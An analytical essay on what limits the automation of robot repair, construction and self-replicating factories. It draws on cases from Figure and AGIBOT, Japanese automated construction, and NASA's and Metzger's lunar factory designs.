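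Just over 80% of the finished robots passed their final tests the first time. At one robot an hour, about one fails every five hours, and someone has to find out what is wrong with it. This repair work would remain even if machines did all the planned assembly steps. AGIBOT had a similar problem with a supplier's parts. It stationed a quality engineer at the supplier for more than three months, and the share that passed first time rose from under 60% to over 95%.

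Figure has automated some of the fault diagnosis for its robots. Its software can often trace a fault to its cause in minutes, and a robot with a minor fault can keep working at reduced performance. For physical repairs, the company is expanding its service operation and has developed tools for servicing robots at customers' sites and in homes. It also has procedures for recalls.

Other companies are starting to sell repairs for humanoids. In September 2026, the Japanese company GMO unveiled a "humanoid ambulance", a van that brings an engineer to broken robots (Euronews, *Japanese company unveils 'robot ambulance' for on-site humanoid repairs*, 2026). The engineer is a person (Ghoshal, *Japan's first robot ambulance works the 9-1-1 lines for humanoids*, 2026), so more humanoids currently mean more repair work for people, as more industrial robots did before them.

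### Robots that have replaced or removed parts

In 2024, researchers at Stanford and Google DeepMind trained a pair of robot arms to replace a finger on another robot's gripper. The arms did the repair autonomously and were filmed in one continuous shot, according to New Atlas' *AI-powered robots can now autonomously repair other bots*. The arms had only simple two-fingered grippers.

The researchers' paper, *ALOHA Unleashed* (2024), explains how the arms did it. One arm picked the new finger up from the table, and the two passed it between them until it pointed the right way. The socket was hard to see, so the spare arm moved its wrist camera to get a better view, which the network had learned to do from human demonstrators. The arms also tried again when something slipped. But they failed if the finger started upside down, because the training data contained too few examples of that.

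The arms actually replaced a robot part, and their retries show what learned control can add to a fixed program. But the researchers had already chosen the repair, supplied the right part and demonstrated the job. The arms didn't have to diagnose a fault or get at a part behind a cover.

Replacing a battery is easier still. In 2025, the Chinese company UBTech showed its Walker S2 humanoid swapping its own battery pack in about three minutes. Its designers had prepared for this job, just as a milling machine's designers prepare for automatic tool changes. Figure's package-sorting robots recharged without swapping batteries. When one ran low, it walked to a wireless charger and another took its place, which requires spare robots.

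A robot at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology in Germany comes closer to dealing with the unexpected. It takes used products apart and can change its plan if a part is stuck or missing. *From CAD to POMDP* (Baumgärtner, Hansjosten and colleagues, 2025) describes the method.

The robot uses the product's computer design files to calculate the directions in which each part can move. In an old product, rust or glue may have blocked some of these directions, so the software works with probabilities instead of treating each direction as either free or blocked, as it could with a new product. After each attempt to remove a part, a depth camera checks whether the part has moved. If it hasn't, the software marks it as stuck and looks for another way.

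The software chooses the plan with the lowest expected total of time taken and penalties for destroying valuable parts. Suppose trying to unscrew a lid takes one minute, and milling it off counts as four once the penalty is included. If the chance that a screw is stuck is p, trying the screws first averages 1 + 4p minutes, because the robot has to mill the lid anyway if they don't turn. That is less than four when p is below 75%, so the robot should try the screws first unless the chance of a stuck screw is higher than that. In simulation, the software tried the screws when rust was unlikely and went straight to milling when rust was likely.

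The researchers then tested the system on real machines. To imitate a stuck screw, they put one of an electric motor's screws back in. The robot detected that the screw was still there, milled off the lid and took out the rotor. When an angle grinder had a screw missing, the robot detected the gap and didn't spend time on it.

When its estimate of the screw's position was slightly off, the robot managed to unscrew it in 60% of attempts. With simple force sensing, which let it feel for the screw head in a spiral, it succeeded in all 30 attempts, though that result is consistent with a true failure rate of nearly 10%.

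The Karlsruhe robot can handle unexpected problems, but only of kinds the researchers anticipated. They programmed the software to allow for stuck or missing parts and gave one of their two robot cells a milling tool. The other cell had no alternative if a screw in the angle grinder was rusted in place. The software also had no way to allow for camera errors about which parts were stuck or missing. A repair also involves more than taking a machine apart. After milling off the lid, a mechanic would need a new one and would have to put the motor back together.

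According to eWeek's *KIT Robot Adapts Mid-Task to Disassemble Broken Machines* (2026), no commercial plant uses the system, and there is no evidence yet on its cost or speed at scale. Even dismantling electric-car batteries, which has an obvious market in recycling, "remains largely manual", according to *RAPID* (Allen, Conway and colleagues, 2026).

### From separate steps to a whole repair

Robots have performed tasks similar to most of the steps in replacing the broken robot cable described earlier, but in different places and under easier conditions.

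| Step | Nearest result so far | What would be harder in the cable repair |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the cause | Software that traces some faults in minutes (Figure) | The wire loses contact only when the elbow bends |
| Opening the machine | 30 out of 30 screws removed (Baumgärtner and colleagues) | The arm may have stopped inside a machine tool |
| Taking out the old part | A rotor removed after milling off the lid (Baumgärtner and colleagues) | The covers have to go back on afterwards |
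| Fitting the new part | A gripper finger replaced (*ALOHA Unleashed*) | A cable bends, and needs the right amount of slack |
| Restarting | A robot back at work in two minutes (Zhang) | The joints need recalibrating and other machines may have moved |

A robot that succeeded at each of these five steps 90% of the time would complete only 59% of repairs. At 99% per step, it would complete 95%.

Tests on everyday tasks suggest that 90% is a realistic success rate for robots doing simple jobs in unfamiliar places. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* describes one system that succeeded 81% of the time across 109 household tasks in ten homes, and another that reached about 90% in new surroundings by checking its work and trying again. A two-armed food-assembly robot completed its whole task 75% of the time after 26 hours of training. Food businesses typically want a success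 rate above 95% before they commit to a robot.

Even the survey's targets for a robot in a commercial kitchen allow about one human takeover an hour at busy times. That rate would be acceptable with cooks nearby, but not in a factory without people.

### Hands, durability or intelligence?

Having a skilled mechanic steer the best available robot by remote control could show what robots still lack for repair work. If the mechanic could do the repair, the robot's body would be good enough and only its intelligence would be lacking. If the mechanic couldn't feel whether a connector had clicked into place, the problem would be the hands. If the repair went well but the robot needed a mechanic every few days, the problem would be durability. The problem could differ from one repair to another.

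Brooks, who co-founded the robot vacuum maker iRobot, thinks hands and touch are the main problem. The human hand has about 17,000 receptors for light touch, according to Fortune (2025). Most robots still use a gripper with two parallel jaws, a design from the 1960s. Brooks says nobody has made jointed fingers that are strong and durable enough for industrial work.

He also doubts that more training data of the current kind will help. He argues that learning from huge data sets worked for speech recognition partly because engineers already knew how to turn sound into a form that kept what listeners need. Videos of hands don't record touch. Holson adds that people who steer robots get hardly any feeling of force, and he estimates the resulting precision at one to three centimetres. Even a mechanic would have trouble fitting a small connector with so little feeling and precision.

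Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) that "hardware is not the bottleneck". He points out that people have used remote manipulators to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and later used them to build underwater structures and perform surgery. He also cites split-hook prostheses, two rigid fingers worked by a cable. They have no sense of touch, yet people who have lost a hand use them to farm and weld.

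These examples are good evidence that crude fingers can do skilled work, but weaker evidence that touch doesn't matter. A person with a split hook can feel some of the load through the cable and harness, and many also have a natural hand to do the fiddly parts. JET's operators had force feedback and parts designed for the job. Surgeons and submarine operators also choose tasks that suit their equipment.

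More recent results don't settle the matter either. The arms that replaced the gripper finger needed only two-fingered grippers and a good camera angle, which supports Binder's view. The Karlsruhe robot supports Brooks's view because it had to feel for its screws, although it did so with ordinary force control rather than anything like a human fingertip. Brooks published his essay in September 2025, and Figure 03 now has touch sensors in its hands and cameras in its palms, according to BMWBlog. Better sensors will help most if the training data also includes touch.

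Ajeya Cotra also leans towards intelligence as the bigger obstacle. In a discussion with Timothy B. Lee for Asterisk, she compared humanoids to self-driving cars, which already had adequate bodies but for years could not deal with traffic. If she is right, better software could make many existing robots much more useful. She was less sure about hands, and wanted to know whether anyone could build a great one for $100 million.

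A lack of intelligence best explains why engineers have to train AGIBOT's robots for each new job, and why a robot that can move to another test station doesn't clear the tablets it left behind, though its arms could probably have done so. Binder expects general AI to solve this problem, because a system that could do every remote job would already have mastered spatial reasoning and real-time control. That seems plausible, but it is a claim about future AI, and he says current systems are not close to it. AI can already prove new mathematical theorems, which shows that a system can become very good at reasoning before it is good at freeing a jammed part.

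Lee thinks hands matter, but that durability and repair costs matter at least as much. He said a prototype costs perhaps a million dollars, runs for an hour or two on a charge and needs repairs after a few days, while a human body can work for decades. If an elbow motor wears out every week and the robot has to go back to the factory, he said, nobody will make money from it. His example was Starship's pavement delivery robots, which seemed to work well six years earlier but still weren't everywhere. Lee said he didn't know exactly why, so the example is better evidence that robots spread slowly than that they break down too often.

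Poor durability explains the trouble with Figure's forearms and the growing demand for people who service humanoids, but not why robots can't yet do the servicing. Durability would matter less if they could. Under the repair arithmetic for the 200-machine plant, a robot that broke down once a week would be no great burden if another robot had the parts and could fix it in two hours. Lee similarly conceded that AI systems that needed only a thousand bodies could get by with humanoids that broke down weekly, by constantly repairing or replacing them.

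He also granted that very cheap and reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks, perhaps after people had redesigned machines with bigger knobs. Binder makes a similar point about tools, which engineers could mount directly on a robot arm instead of giving them handles. If they are right, robots will probably first take over repairs on equipment designed for robots to work on.

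## Why is construction harder to automate than manufacturing?

To multiply, a machine industry would have to build its own buildings, foundations and power lines as well as its own machines. Construction is harder to automate than factory work mainly because the product stays where it is built. The machines have to travel to it, work on whatever ground and in whatever weather they find, and leave when the job is over. Companies have automated large parts of some jobs by making the site more like a factory, but they have to do that again at every site. People still set up the machines, handle the awkward corners and make the repairs.

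### What changes on a site

In a car plant, the car body moves past robots that are bolted to the floor, and engineers can spend months adjusting a robot that will repeat one job for years. On a building site, workers have to bring a welding robot to each column, fix it in place, and take it away again afterwards. The time this costs comes straight off the time the robot saves:

time saved = floors × time saved per floor − time to set up and remove the machines

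If setting up and removing the machines takes 30 days and they save two days a floor, a 15-storey building takes as long as it would without them, and a 30-storey one finishes 30 days sooner.

Japan's big contractors met this problem early. *Japan's Skyscraper Factories* (Potter, 2021) traces their work from a robot that sprayed fireproofing in 1983 to more than 100 kinds of single-task robot by the 1990s. Many were very fast at their tasks, but they took a long time to set up and couldn't reach into narrow spaces. They also got in the way of other trades, because they had to work without interruption while people kept a safe distance. Even when a robot finished early, the next trade often wasn't ready to start.

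Weather and ground conditions add variation to construction that a factory doesn't have. In Japan's snowiest regions, dam building stops for the winter, according to the infrastructure ministry's casebook on dam sites. CREtech's *Japan Wants Robots to Help Build Its Skyscrapers* reports that building a 30-storey office tower takes about half a million person-days, a number that has changed little over the years.

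### Japan's skyscraper factories

From the late 1980s, the contractors tried to solve these problems by putting a factory on top of the building. *Development and Application of the SMART System* (Maeda, 1994) describes how Maeda's company, Shimizu, built a 20-storey bank building in Nagoya this way. Workers assembled a roof structure on the ground and raised it on four towers. The system then built one floor at a time beneath the roof, jacking the 1,200-tonne platform up a storey after each one. Each lift took an hour and a half.

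Computer-controlled hoists carried columns, beams, floor slabs and wall panels from the ground to their final positions, and one operator supervised all the hoists. Engineers had redesigned the joints so that a column would stand by itself once a hoist inserted it. Robots welded the columns, with one worker for every two or three robots. A laser measured whether a column was leaning, but a person read the result and straightened the column. The weather was wet or windy about a fifth of the time but never stopped the work.

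The system halved the labour needed for the work it took over, and Maeda estimated that it cut labour across the whole project by about 30%. If the other work needed as much labour as usual, the work the system took over would normally have made up about 60% of the project's labour. The remaining workers did monitoring, maintenance and quality checks, much like workers in a highly automated factory.

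Setting up the site factory was a problem, so when Shimizu used the system again on a 30-storey tower in Yokohama, its top priority was to make the system easier to assemble and dismantle, according to Maeda and Miyatake in *Improvement of a Computer Integrated and Automated Construction System for High-rise Building*. Relative to the amount of equipment, which was larger in Yokohama, specialists spent about half as many hours on assembly, adjustment and maintenance as they had in Nagoya. The time per floor also fell from 7 days to 5.5 as engineers fixed early faults and workers gained practice. But Maeda and Miyatake acknowledged that such large projects are uncommon and that the system still had to become economically attractive.

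Kajima, another large contractor, kept its factory at ground level. Its AMURAD system built the top floor first, pushed it up with ten jacks, and built the next floor underneath. Sekiguchi, Honma and colleagues report in *The Development and Application of an Automatic Building Construction System* that, on a nine-storey block of flats, the system needed 22% fewer workers overall and finished about two months early. A person still steered the machine that put the columns and slabs in place.

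A third contractor, Obayashi, had two systems, one for steel buildings and one for concrete. When it used the steel system for the fifth time, on a 22-storey office building, it compared several plans for time and cost, then chose to put the factory over only part of the building, including the core, and build the rest conventionally (Ikeda and Harada, 2006, *Application of the Automated Building Construction System Using the Conventional Construction Method*).

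Potter found at least 60 recorded uses of such systems but no sign that any was still in use by 2021. Setup usually took a month but sometimes up to three. One system saved no time on an eight-storey building. Kajima calculated that AMURAD would pay for itself after about eight buildings, which Potter takes to mean at least 20 years. The first building took ten months, and eight like it in a row would take less than seven years, so Potter's figure must allow for bigger buildings or gaps between suitable projects.

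Potter also argues that the systems improved too slowly. A factory can test a small change on thousands of products, but a site factory makes one building at a time, so its engineers wait months or years for results, and each attempt is extremely expensive.

A South Korean project tried to cut costs with a lighter, reusable site factory. The project cost about $20 million and ended in 2011 with a seven-storey test building, as Lee (2015) reports in *Comparative Performance Analysis of Robot-based Automated Construction System*. Workers built the steel frame of the first three floors conventionally at about $34,000 a floor, and the robotic system built the other four at about $216,000 a floor. Lee gives the productivity gain as 9.5%, but the simulated rates behind it, 6.73 and 7.06 girders an hour, differ by only about 5%.

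The test put the robotic system at a disadvantage, because the system was designed for buildings of 40 storeys or more. If everything except the steel frame is a one-off cost, spreading those costs over 40 floors would bring the robotic method down to roughly $53,000 a floor, still about one and a half times the conventional cost in the test.

The Korean robot tightened bolts very reliably, moving on only when each one had reached the required torque. But when the holes in two pieces of steel didn't quite line up, it couldn't widen them with a reamer as an ironworker could, so the steel had to fit to within 1.5 millimetres instead of the usual 2. People still straightened the frame, welded it and did the finishing work.

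### Self-driving machines on dams and earthworks

Kajima has had more success with dams. Naruse Dam in northern Japan is 114.5 metres high and 755 metres long, according to the University of Tokyo, and consists mostly of gravel and sand mixed with cement. Machines repeatedly spread this material in layers and roll it flat across a wide area with few obstacles, so the job is probably more like factory work than almost any other in construction.

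The machines are ordinary bulldozers, rollers and dump trucks with added satellite positioning, laser scanners and computers, according to *A4CSEL* by the Kajima, Maeda, Takenaka Civil Engineering Joint Venture. They stop automatically if they detect a person or an obstacle. In the best case, self-driving machines covered 98% of the area of a layer, according to *Material Transport System Using Automated Dump Trucks at a CSG Dam* by Ishikawa, Takagi and colleagues (2024). Kajima later added self-driving trucks, so that every step from mixing the material to compacting it was automated. One person can supervise up to seven of the trucks, according to Kajima's award entry of the same name (2025).

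Iwate Prefecture's *Building a Beautiful Prefecture News* (2025) reports that three people in a control room 400 kilometres from the site ran 14 machines day and night. The project broke a national record, set in 1960, for the amount of material placed in a month. The builders told visitors that they could attempt this only because the job was so large, and that they hoped to use the system on ordinary earthworks next.

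This is probably the best result so far in automated construction, but it gives little evidence of how long the site could run without people. Besides the three controllers, the site needs people to fuel and repair the machines, and none of these accounts gives the number of mechanics or how often people had to intervene. The 98% is a maximum, and it measures area rather than labour. Even if every layer had reached 98%, the remaining 2% of the dam's 4.3 million cubic metres of cemented gravel would be about 86,000 cubic metres, or more than 30 Olympic swimming pools.

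Obayashi's robots at a dam in central Japan could even raise the moulds for the concrete, a job that normally takes several skilled workers. But productivity rose by only about 10%, because people still had to be on site in case something went wrong, according to the news agency UNB. The company hoped eventually to cut building time by 30%. A worker on standby costs as much as one driving a bulldozer, so the savings depend on how rarely someone has to intervene and how long the machines can be left until that person arrives.

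Less regular dams are also taking longer to automate. At Shin-Maruyama, builders are raising a dam by building a new one partly on top of it, while the old one continues to control floods. Araki describes a series of automation trials there in *DX Trials of an Autonomous Concrete-Placing System*. In the fourth trial, in October 2025, a cable crane carried concrete to its target by itself, and an excavator with large vibrators compacted the concrete under remote and automatic control.

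Contractors are now starting to use similar machines on smaller jobs. Japan's construction machinery association reports that machines run by T-iCraft, the contractor Taisei's control system, have loaded, hauled and spread fill on a real project with nobody on board (JCMA, 2026). The builders first marked off the work area and added several layers of safety measures, which kept other trades out of the machines' way.

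Few of the Japanese infrastructure ministry's own projects use automated or remotely controlled machines yet. In the year to March 2026, the ministry counted nine projects with automated machines, up from four, and 41 with remotely controlled ones, up from 21, according to *Results of the Second Year of i-Construction 2.0* (MLIT, 2026). On one coastal project, a regional firm had a person operate the excavator remotely and used a self-driving tracked truck to carry the material away and dump it.

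### Bricks and solar panels

Bricklaying has been hard to automate, although it seems well suited to machines and inventors have been patenting bricklaying machines since 1899. Potter's *Where are the robotic bricklayers* (2021) attributes much of the difficulty to mortar, which gets thicker or thinner as workers move it and varies from batch to batch. Bricklayers keep checking whether the wall is level and make small corrections, so the job needs constant feedback as well as repeated movements.

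The American robot SAM100 lays bricks with mortar, at best about five times as fast as a person, according to Potter. But it can't turn corners or finish the joints, and on short walls it has trouble beating human bricklayers. One mason moves and loads it, and another removes excess mortar and lays the bricks it can't reach, according to The Constructor. It also needs a technician on site. Even on a long, straight wall, three people with a robot that does the work of five masons would each lay at most about 1.7 times as many bricks as a mason working without one.

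Small changes elsewhere on the site could also stop the robot. On one job, the wall had too little bracing for SAM's heavy platform, which delayed the whole project. On another, the masons changed the size of the bricks, and somebody had to redo the robot's digital map of where each one went.

SAM's maker, Construction Robotics, had used its machines on 165 sites by November 2019, according to Fortune (2019). That number apparently includes MULE, an arm that lifts blocks of up to 61 kilograms but relies on a mason's judgement to guide them into place. By 2021 the company had found more buyers for MULE than for SAM and was promoting it more.

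Hadrian X, from the Australian company FBR, uses adhesive instead of mortar. It is a truck with a long boom that carries concrete blocks to a robot arm at the end, so it can build all the walls of a small house while being repositioned only a few times. In 2021 it could lay about 200 blocks an hour, which would be 1,600 in an eight-hour day. An American mason lays about 400 a day, although the blocks differ. On the early projects, people fitted the steel reinforcement by hand. Autodesk's *This bricklaying robot is changing the future of construction* repeats the claim that Hadrian X can work without human intervention, but that can apply only to laying the blocks.

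Progress since then has been slow. According to AI Home Building, an anonymous website, the machine has built homes in Perth since 2023 and finished its first American demonstration in September 2024, with walls that passed inspection.

Solar farms should be easier to automate than most construction, because workers install the same panel thousands of times, in straight rows on open ground. In 2024 the American power company AES introduced Maximo, a robot that installs panels, and said it could halve the time and cost of that step. The claim is the company's own and doesn't cover the rest of the job, which includes levelling the ground, building foundations, wiring the panels and connecting them to the grid.

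### Moving the work into factories

Prefabrication avoids many of these problems by making large pieces of a building in a factory and only joining them on site. It may also deserve much of the credit for the results of Japan's automated systems. Obayashi's system for concrete towers, Big Canopy, had a climbing roof with cranes underneath, and put up the buildings from precast parts. Furuya, Shiokawa and colleagues (2000), in *Present Circumstances of an Automated Construction System for High-Rise Reinforced Concrete Buildings*, compared the labour needed for the structure, with conventional building set to 100:

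| Method | Labour for the structure |
|---|---|
| Conventional | 100 |
| Standardised moulds for the concrete | 72.9 |
| Precast parts with two ordinary tower cranes | 38.6 |
| Precast parts with Big Canopy (three buildings) | 20.0 to 26.0 |

Precast parts alone saved about 61 points, and Big Canopy saved another 13 to 19, so roughly four-fifths of the total saving needed no automated system. The index doesn't cover finishing work. It also probably leaves out the labour in the factory that cast the parts, which would mean some of the work had moved to the factory, where it is easier to automate.

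Transport and cost are the main limits on the use of precast concrete. According to MLIT, it accounted for 95% of small structures on the ministry's projects in 2016, 49% of medium ones and 13% of large ones. Large pieces need special vehicles and roads that can carry them. The ministry now wants its designers to weigh labour savings against price, and from 2026 it is making precast the default for some large structures of standard sizes.

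Prefabrication also doesn't change the ground at the site. Somebody still has to dig, lay foundations, lift and join the pieces, and connect the pipes and cables. To save time and labour on joining, Shimizu used completely dry joints in the precast frame of a 16-storey office building in Nagoya, according to Shinkenchiku's *Nagoya Shimizu* (2024). But if a piece doesn't fit, a person can grind it, pack out the gap or widen a hole, while a machine that can only join pieces that fit has to wait for a replacement.

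A machine industry could put up thousands of copies of one plain factory hall, choose flat sites, and keep people out of the way, so it could spread the cost of its equipment much further than Kajima or Shimizu could. The poor economics of automated skyscrapers are therefore weak evidence about how fast machines could build factories for themselves. Foundations and power lines would be harder to standardise because they have to suit the local ground.

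### General-purpose machines on site

The alternative is to send machines that can handle the site as it is. The bulldozers at Naruse are a step in this direction, because they are ordinary models that can drive to another job without anyone taking a factory apart. But each can do only a few kinds of work, and the software needs a site where the work repeats.

Remote control gives an idea of what better software could add. On a project in the mountains of Nara, one operator in an office eight kilometres away switched between two excavators over a satellite link. According to MLIT, this and remote monitoring of the mixing plant reduced the workers' labour by about 28%. The excavators were physically able to do their work and lacked only the operator's skill, but the project doesn't show that any machine has the hands to connect pipes or wire a switchboard.

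For work inside buildings, Shimizu has gone back to separate robots that work alongside people. World Construction Network describes robots that carry materials, weld steel columns and fit ceiling boards. If these robots can navigate on their own, they should need less setup than the single-task robots of the 1980s. Robots with learned control might eventually do the connections and rework too, but there is no example in the construction record of a robot that moves freely from one trade to another.

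Under either route, the construction machines would still need repairs. Maintenance was one of the jobs people kept at Shimizu's Nagoya site, and SAM100 needs its technician. Repairs are also harder on a site than in a factory. Excavators burst hydraulic hoses and lose tracks in mud, perhaps hours from the nearest workshop. If a repair takes two hours and a repair robot needs another two to get there, each robot can do only half as many repairs as it could without the travel, so the site needs at least twice as many robots. A machine crew could reduce this problem by bringing spare excavators and sending broken ones back to a workshop designed for robots. But another machine would first have to pull the disabled ten-tonne excavator out of the mud and load it onto a truck.

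## What would a machine system have to make to build its own successor?

To build its own successor, a machine system needs every part of the new machine, the energy to make and join the parts, and instructions for doing so. The mathematician John von Neumann showed in the late 1940s that this is logically possible. Later design studies suggest that most of a machine's weight is fairly easy to make from common materials. The small remainder, mainly chips, motors, bearings and precise instruments, is hard to make, and assembling the machine and keeping it in repair are also difficult.

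### Von Neumann's constructor

A machine that copies itself seems to need a plan of itself. But if the plan is part of the machine, it would have to include a plan of the plan, and so on without end. Von Neumann got round this by having the machine use the plan in two different ways. His machine has four components:

- a constructor, which builds whatever machine a description specifies
- a copier, which duplicates any description without carrying it out
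- a controller, which switches the other two on and off
- a tape with a description of the constructor, copier and controller, but not of the tape itself

The controller first runs the copier, which makes a second tape. It then runs the constructor, which follows the first tape to build a new constructor, copier and controller. Finally, it attaches the second tape to the new machine and releases the machine, which can then repeat the process.

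The constructor follows the tape's instructions, while the copier duplicates its marks without interpreting them. As Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle explain in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004), this double use avoids the paradox. The tape doesn't have to describe itself, because the copier can duplicate it whatever it contains. Living cells similarly read their DNA to make proteins and copy it for their offspring.

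The tape can also describe an extra machine, so a factory could make something useful as well as copy itself. An error in the extra machine's description would pass to every later copy, but an error in the constructor or its description would usually stop reproduction.

Von Neumann's machine floats among an unlimited supply of ready-made parts of about a dozen kinds, including girders, switches and "muscles" that contract. It picks up a part, tests it, and throws it back if it is the wrong one. Von Neumann left fuel and energy for later, and nothing wears out. Freitas and Gilbreath (1982), in *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, the report of a NASA study, point out that the machine is given parts that are already fairly advanced. Von Neumann later gave a rigorous version for patterns on an endless grid of squares, but it also leaves out mining, chemistry and repair.

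He knew that the choice of parts could make the problem trivial. The NASA team gave the example of a robot that only had to put a fuse into another, otherwise complete robot, which would make "reproduction" very simple.

### Closure and the last few per cent

A system can lack closure in its materials, parts, energy or information. A factory might make all its own parts and power but still need engineers elsewhere to write its programs. To test for closure of parts, Freitas and Gilbreath imagine taking the whole factory apart and asking whether it could make every piece. It also has to make enough of each piece, fast enough. A grinder that makes the right kind of bearing but finishes only one a week can't supply a copy of the factory that needs 500 of them within a year.

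Adding a machine to make one missing part can add other parts to the list of what the factory must make. To make bearings, for example, a factory needs a grinder. The grinder contains a motor and an abrasive wheel, which take other machines to make. Suppose a factory starts with 1,000 kinds of part, and making each kind requires r new kinds on average. The full list then has 1,000 ÷ (1 − r) kinds, which is 2,000 if r is 0.5 and 100,000 if r is 0.99. If r is 1 or more, the list never ends.

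The list of things the system must make is finite, because the world's existing machines contain a finite number of kinds of part. But this doesn't rule out that the smallest complete system is as large as the whole economy. Freitas and Zachary (1981), who worked from the same NASA study, wrote that the minimum size of a self-sufficient machine economy was unknown.

Rare chemical elements show why the last few per cent can cost so much. For each element, the amount of soil a lunar factory must process per kilogram of machinery is:

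soil needed = share of the element in the machine ÷ (its share in the soil × the fraction recovered)

The soil of the Moon's dark plains is 13.2% iron but has only 14.4 parts per million of copper. Suppose a machine is half iron and 0.1% copper, and the factory recovers 93% of each element. For each kilogram of machine, the factory needs about 4 kilograms of soil to get enough iron and about 75 kilograms to get enough copper. With only 4 kilograms, it would be less than a gram short of copper, but making up that shortage means digging up about 18 times as much soil.

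Freitas and Zachary did this calculation for three lists of elements:

| What the machinery is made of | Number of elements | Soil per kilogram for full closure |
|---|---|---|
| The NASA team's own factory design | 18 | 45 kg |
| The average mix of minerals Americans used, without fuels | 28 | 1,631 kg |
| The materials used by US industry | 84 | 2,984 kg |

In all three cases, 2 to 14 kilograms of soil would provide more than 90% of the material. A 100-tonne factory that copied itself in a year would have to dig up 4,500 tonnes of soil with the first list and nearly 300,000 tonnes with the last. The NASA team therefore avoided the rare elements where it could, for example by using aluminium wire insulated with spun basalt.

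These figures cover only raw elements. A factory with plenty of pure silicon is still far from being able to make a chip, so closure of parts is probably harder to achieve than the table suggests.

### NASA's lunar factory

The NASA team, which met at the University of Santa Clara in the summer of 1980, designed a 100-tonne "seed" that would land on the Moon and unfold over a year into a disc-shaped factory 120 metres across, with a roof of solar cells. Robots would dig soil from a surrounding pit, chemical plants would separate it, and other machines would cast, finish and assemble parts. After the first year, the factory would make 100 tonnes of its own components a year, enough for one copy.

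Many later accounts repeat that such a factory could make 90% to 96% of itself and import the rest as "vitamins", meaning light parts that are hard to make, such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments. That range comes from earlier studies of space factories that didn't copy themselves. According to Freitas and Merkle, the 1980 team aimed for 100% closure, meaning the factory would supply all its own materials, energy and parts, including chips, though information might still come from Earth. Freitas was on the team, so his later accounts aren't an independent check. The team did think importing the last 5% to 10% might be more economical.

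The team didn't show that the design could meet its goal for parts. *LMF Parts Fabrication Sector*, an appendix to the study, explains that a complete parts list would probably have taken tens of thousands of hours to compile. The team instead argued that four processes (plaster casting, metal vapour deposition, extrusion and laser machining) could make most kinds of part found in ordinary machines.

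It also assumed that the average part weighs 0.1 kilograms, which gives a million parts, and that there are 1,000 parts of each kind, which gives 1,000 kinds. Neither assumption came from a detailed design. FANUC's repair service alone stocks 19,000 types of spare part. A lunar factory with its own mines and chemical plants could manage with 1,000 types only through extreme standardisation.

The schedule was also tight. One casting robot had to prepare a mould about every 30 seconds, all year. If it was idle for a tenth of the time, the copy would be about 40 days late.

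The chip plant was the weakest part of the estimate. The appendix gives it a mass of 7 tonnes, based on a personal communication. Today's most advanced lithography machines, which print the patterns on chips, each weigh more than the whole seed. A lunar factory could use far cruder chips, but it would still need pure chemicals, clean rooms and accurate optics. The low end of the team's range for the whole seed, 63 tonnes, doesn't include the chip plant.

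Four mobile robots, each weighing a tonne, had to maintain the system and assemble finished machines. The team took the number of repair robots partly from a British design for a starship. Working around the clock, four robots would provide about 35,000 hours of work a year. If they spent half their time on repairs, and each repair took two hours, they could do about 8,800 repairs a year. With a million parts, they could keep up only if the average part needed attention no more than once every 114 years. That may be reasonable for bolts and brackets, but not for pumps and bearings working in moon dust.

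*LMF Assembly Sector*, another appendix, acknowledges that nobody had tried to build such a robot and calls for more research before anyone designs or launches the factory. It also describes a Japanese plan for factories with computer-controlled maintenance by 2000 to 2005, a goal that even FANUC's plants don't seem to have reached.

### How imports add up

Even if each factory needs few imported parts, the total becomes large as the number of factories grows. Suppose each 100-tonne copy needs 4 tonnes of imports. Growing from 1 factory to 1,024 takes 1,023 copies, or 4,092 tonnes of imports. The next doubling would take another 4,096 tonnes, slightly more than all the previous doublings combined.

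Each imported tonne makes 25 tonnes of new factory possible. But if the supplier can send only 400 tonnes a year, the system can add at most 100 factories a year, however many it already has.

Repairs would lower that limit further. If imported parts last ten years on average, each factory needs 0.4 tonnes of replacements a year. At 1,000 factories, replacements would use up all 400 tonnes and growth would stop. A system that can't make its own chips or bearings therefore has a maximum size, which depends on how much it can import and how long the imported parts last.

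### Metzger's staged alternative

*Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2016) proposes starting with machines that can't copy themselves. The first load sent to the Moon would weigh about 7.7 tonnes and include excavators, chemical plants, a metal refinery, a machine for making solar cells, eight 3D printers and three humanoid robots. These would build a second generation out of poor alloys, so it would be heavier and cruder than the first. Each later generation would make a wider range of materials and more of its own electronics.

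| Generation | Electronics made on the Moon | Weight compared with the first generation's machines | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 and 2.5 | None, then crude components | 2.5 times | People steer the robots from Earth |
| 3.0 | 90% | 1.5 times | The same, with experiments in autonomy |
| 4.0 | 95% | Equal | Closely supervised autonomy |
| 5.0 | 99% | Equal | Loosely supervised autonomy |
| 6.0 | 100% | Equal | Nearly full autonomy |

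Earth would have to send only 12 tonnes in total over about 20 years for the Moon to end up with 156 tonnes of equipment and 60 humanoid robots. Sending 41 tonnes would allow much faster growth, to as much as 40,000 tonnes of equipment and 100,000 robots. Full closure matters in the model because the mass of chips launched from Earth would grow exponentially if the Moon never made its own.

This plan deals with imports better than the NASA design does, because the chip plant doesn't have to be in the first load. Each copy also doesn't have to be self-contained, since one laboratory could make chips for the whole Moon, much as a few places supply the Earth.

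Metzger and colleagues set the percentages of locally made electronics as targets in their model, so these figures aren't evidence that a lunar industry could reach them. If generation 5.0 made 95% of its electronics instead of 99%, it would have to import five times as many. The fast case also assumes that each printer produces 0.5 kilograms an hour. Commercial printers managed 0.10 to 0.15 at the time, and at that speed each generation might have to work for ten years to produce the next. Metzger and colleagues suggest printing moulds and casting most parts instead. They leave out the cost of developing the technology and of paying people on Earth to steer the robots.

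They deal with breakdowns mostly by replacing machines. Apart from the robots and solar cells, each generation's machines retire when the next is ready, though in practice the old machines could stay in service to cover for new ones that failed. Until then, the humanoids do the maintenance. The later generations depend on the authors' forecast that within a couple of decades robots would be good enough to build lithography machines as easily as people do.

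### Machines that have copied themselves

Inventors have built simple self-copying machines since the 1950s. *From Idea to Reality*, a history of the subject, describes two early examples by the geneticist Lionel Penrose and the chemist Homer Jacobson. Penrose made wooden pieces that hooked together when he shook them in a tray. If he started with a pair hooked in a particular way, loose pieces formed more pairs of the same kind. Jacobson used powered carriages on a model railway. A pair of carriages parked on a siding could make passing carriages form an identical pair on the next siding.

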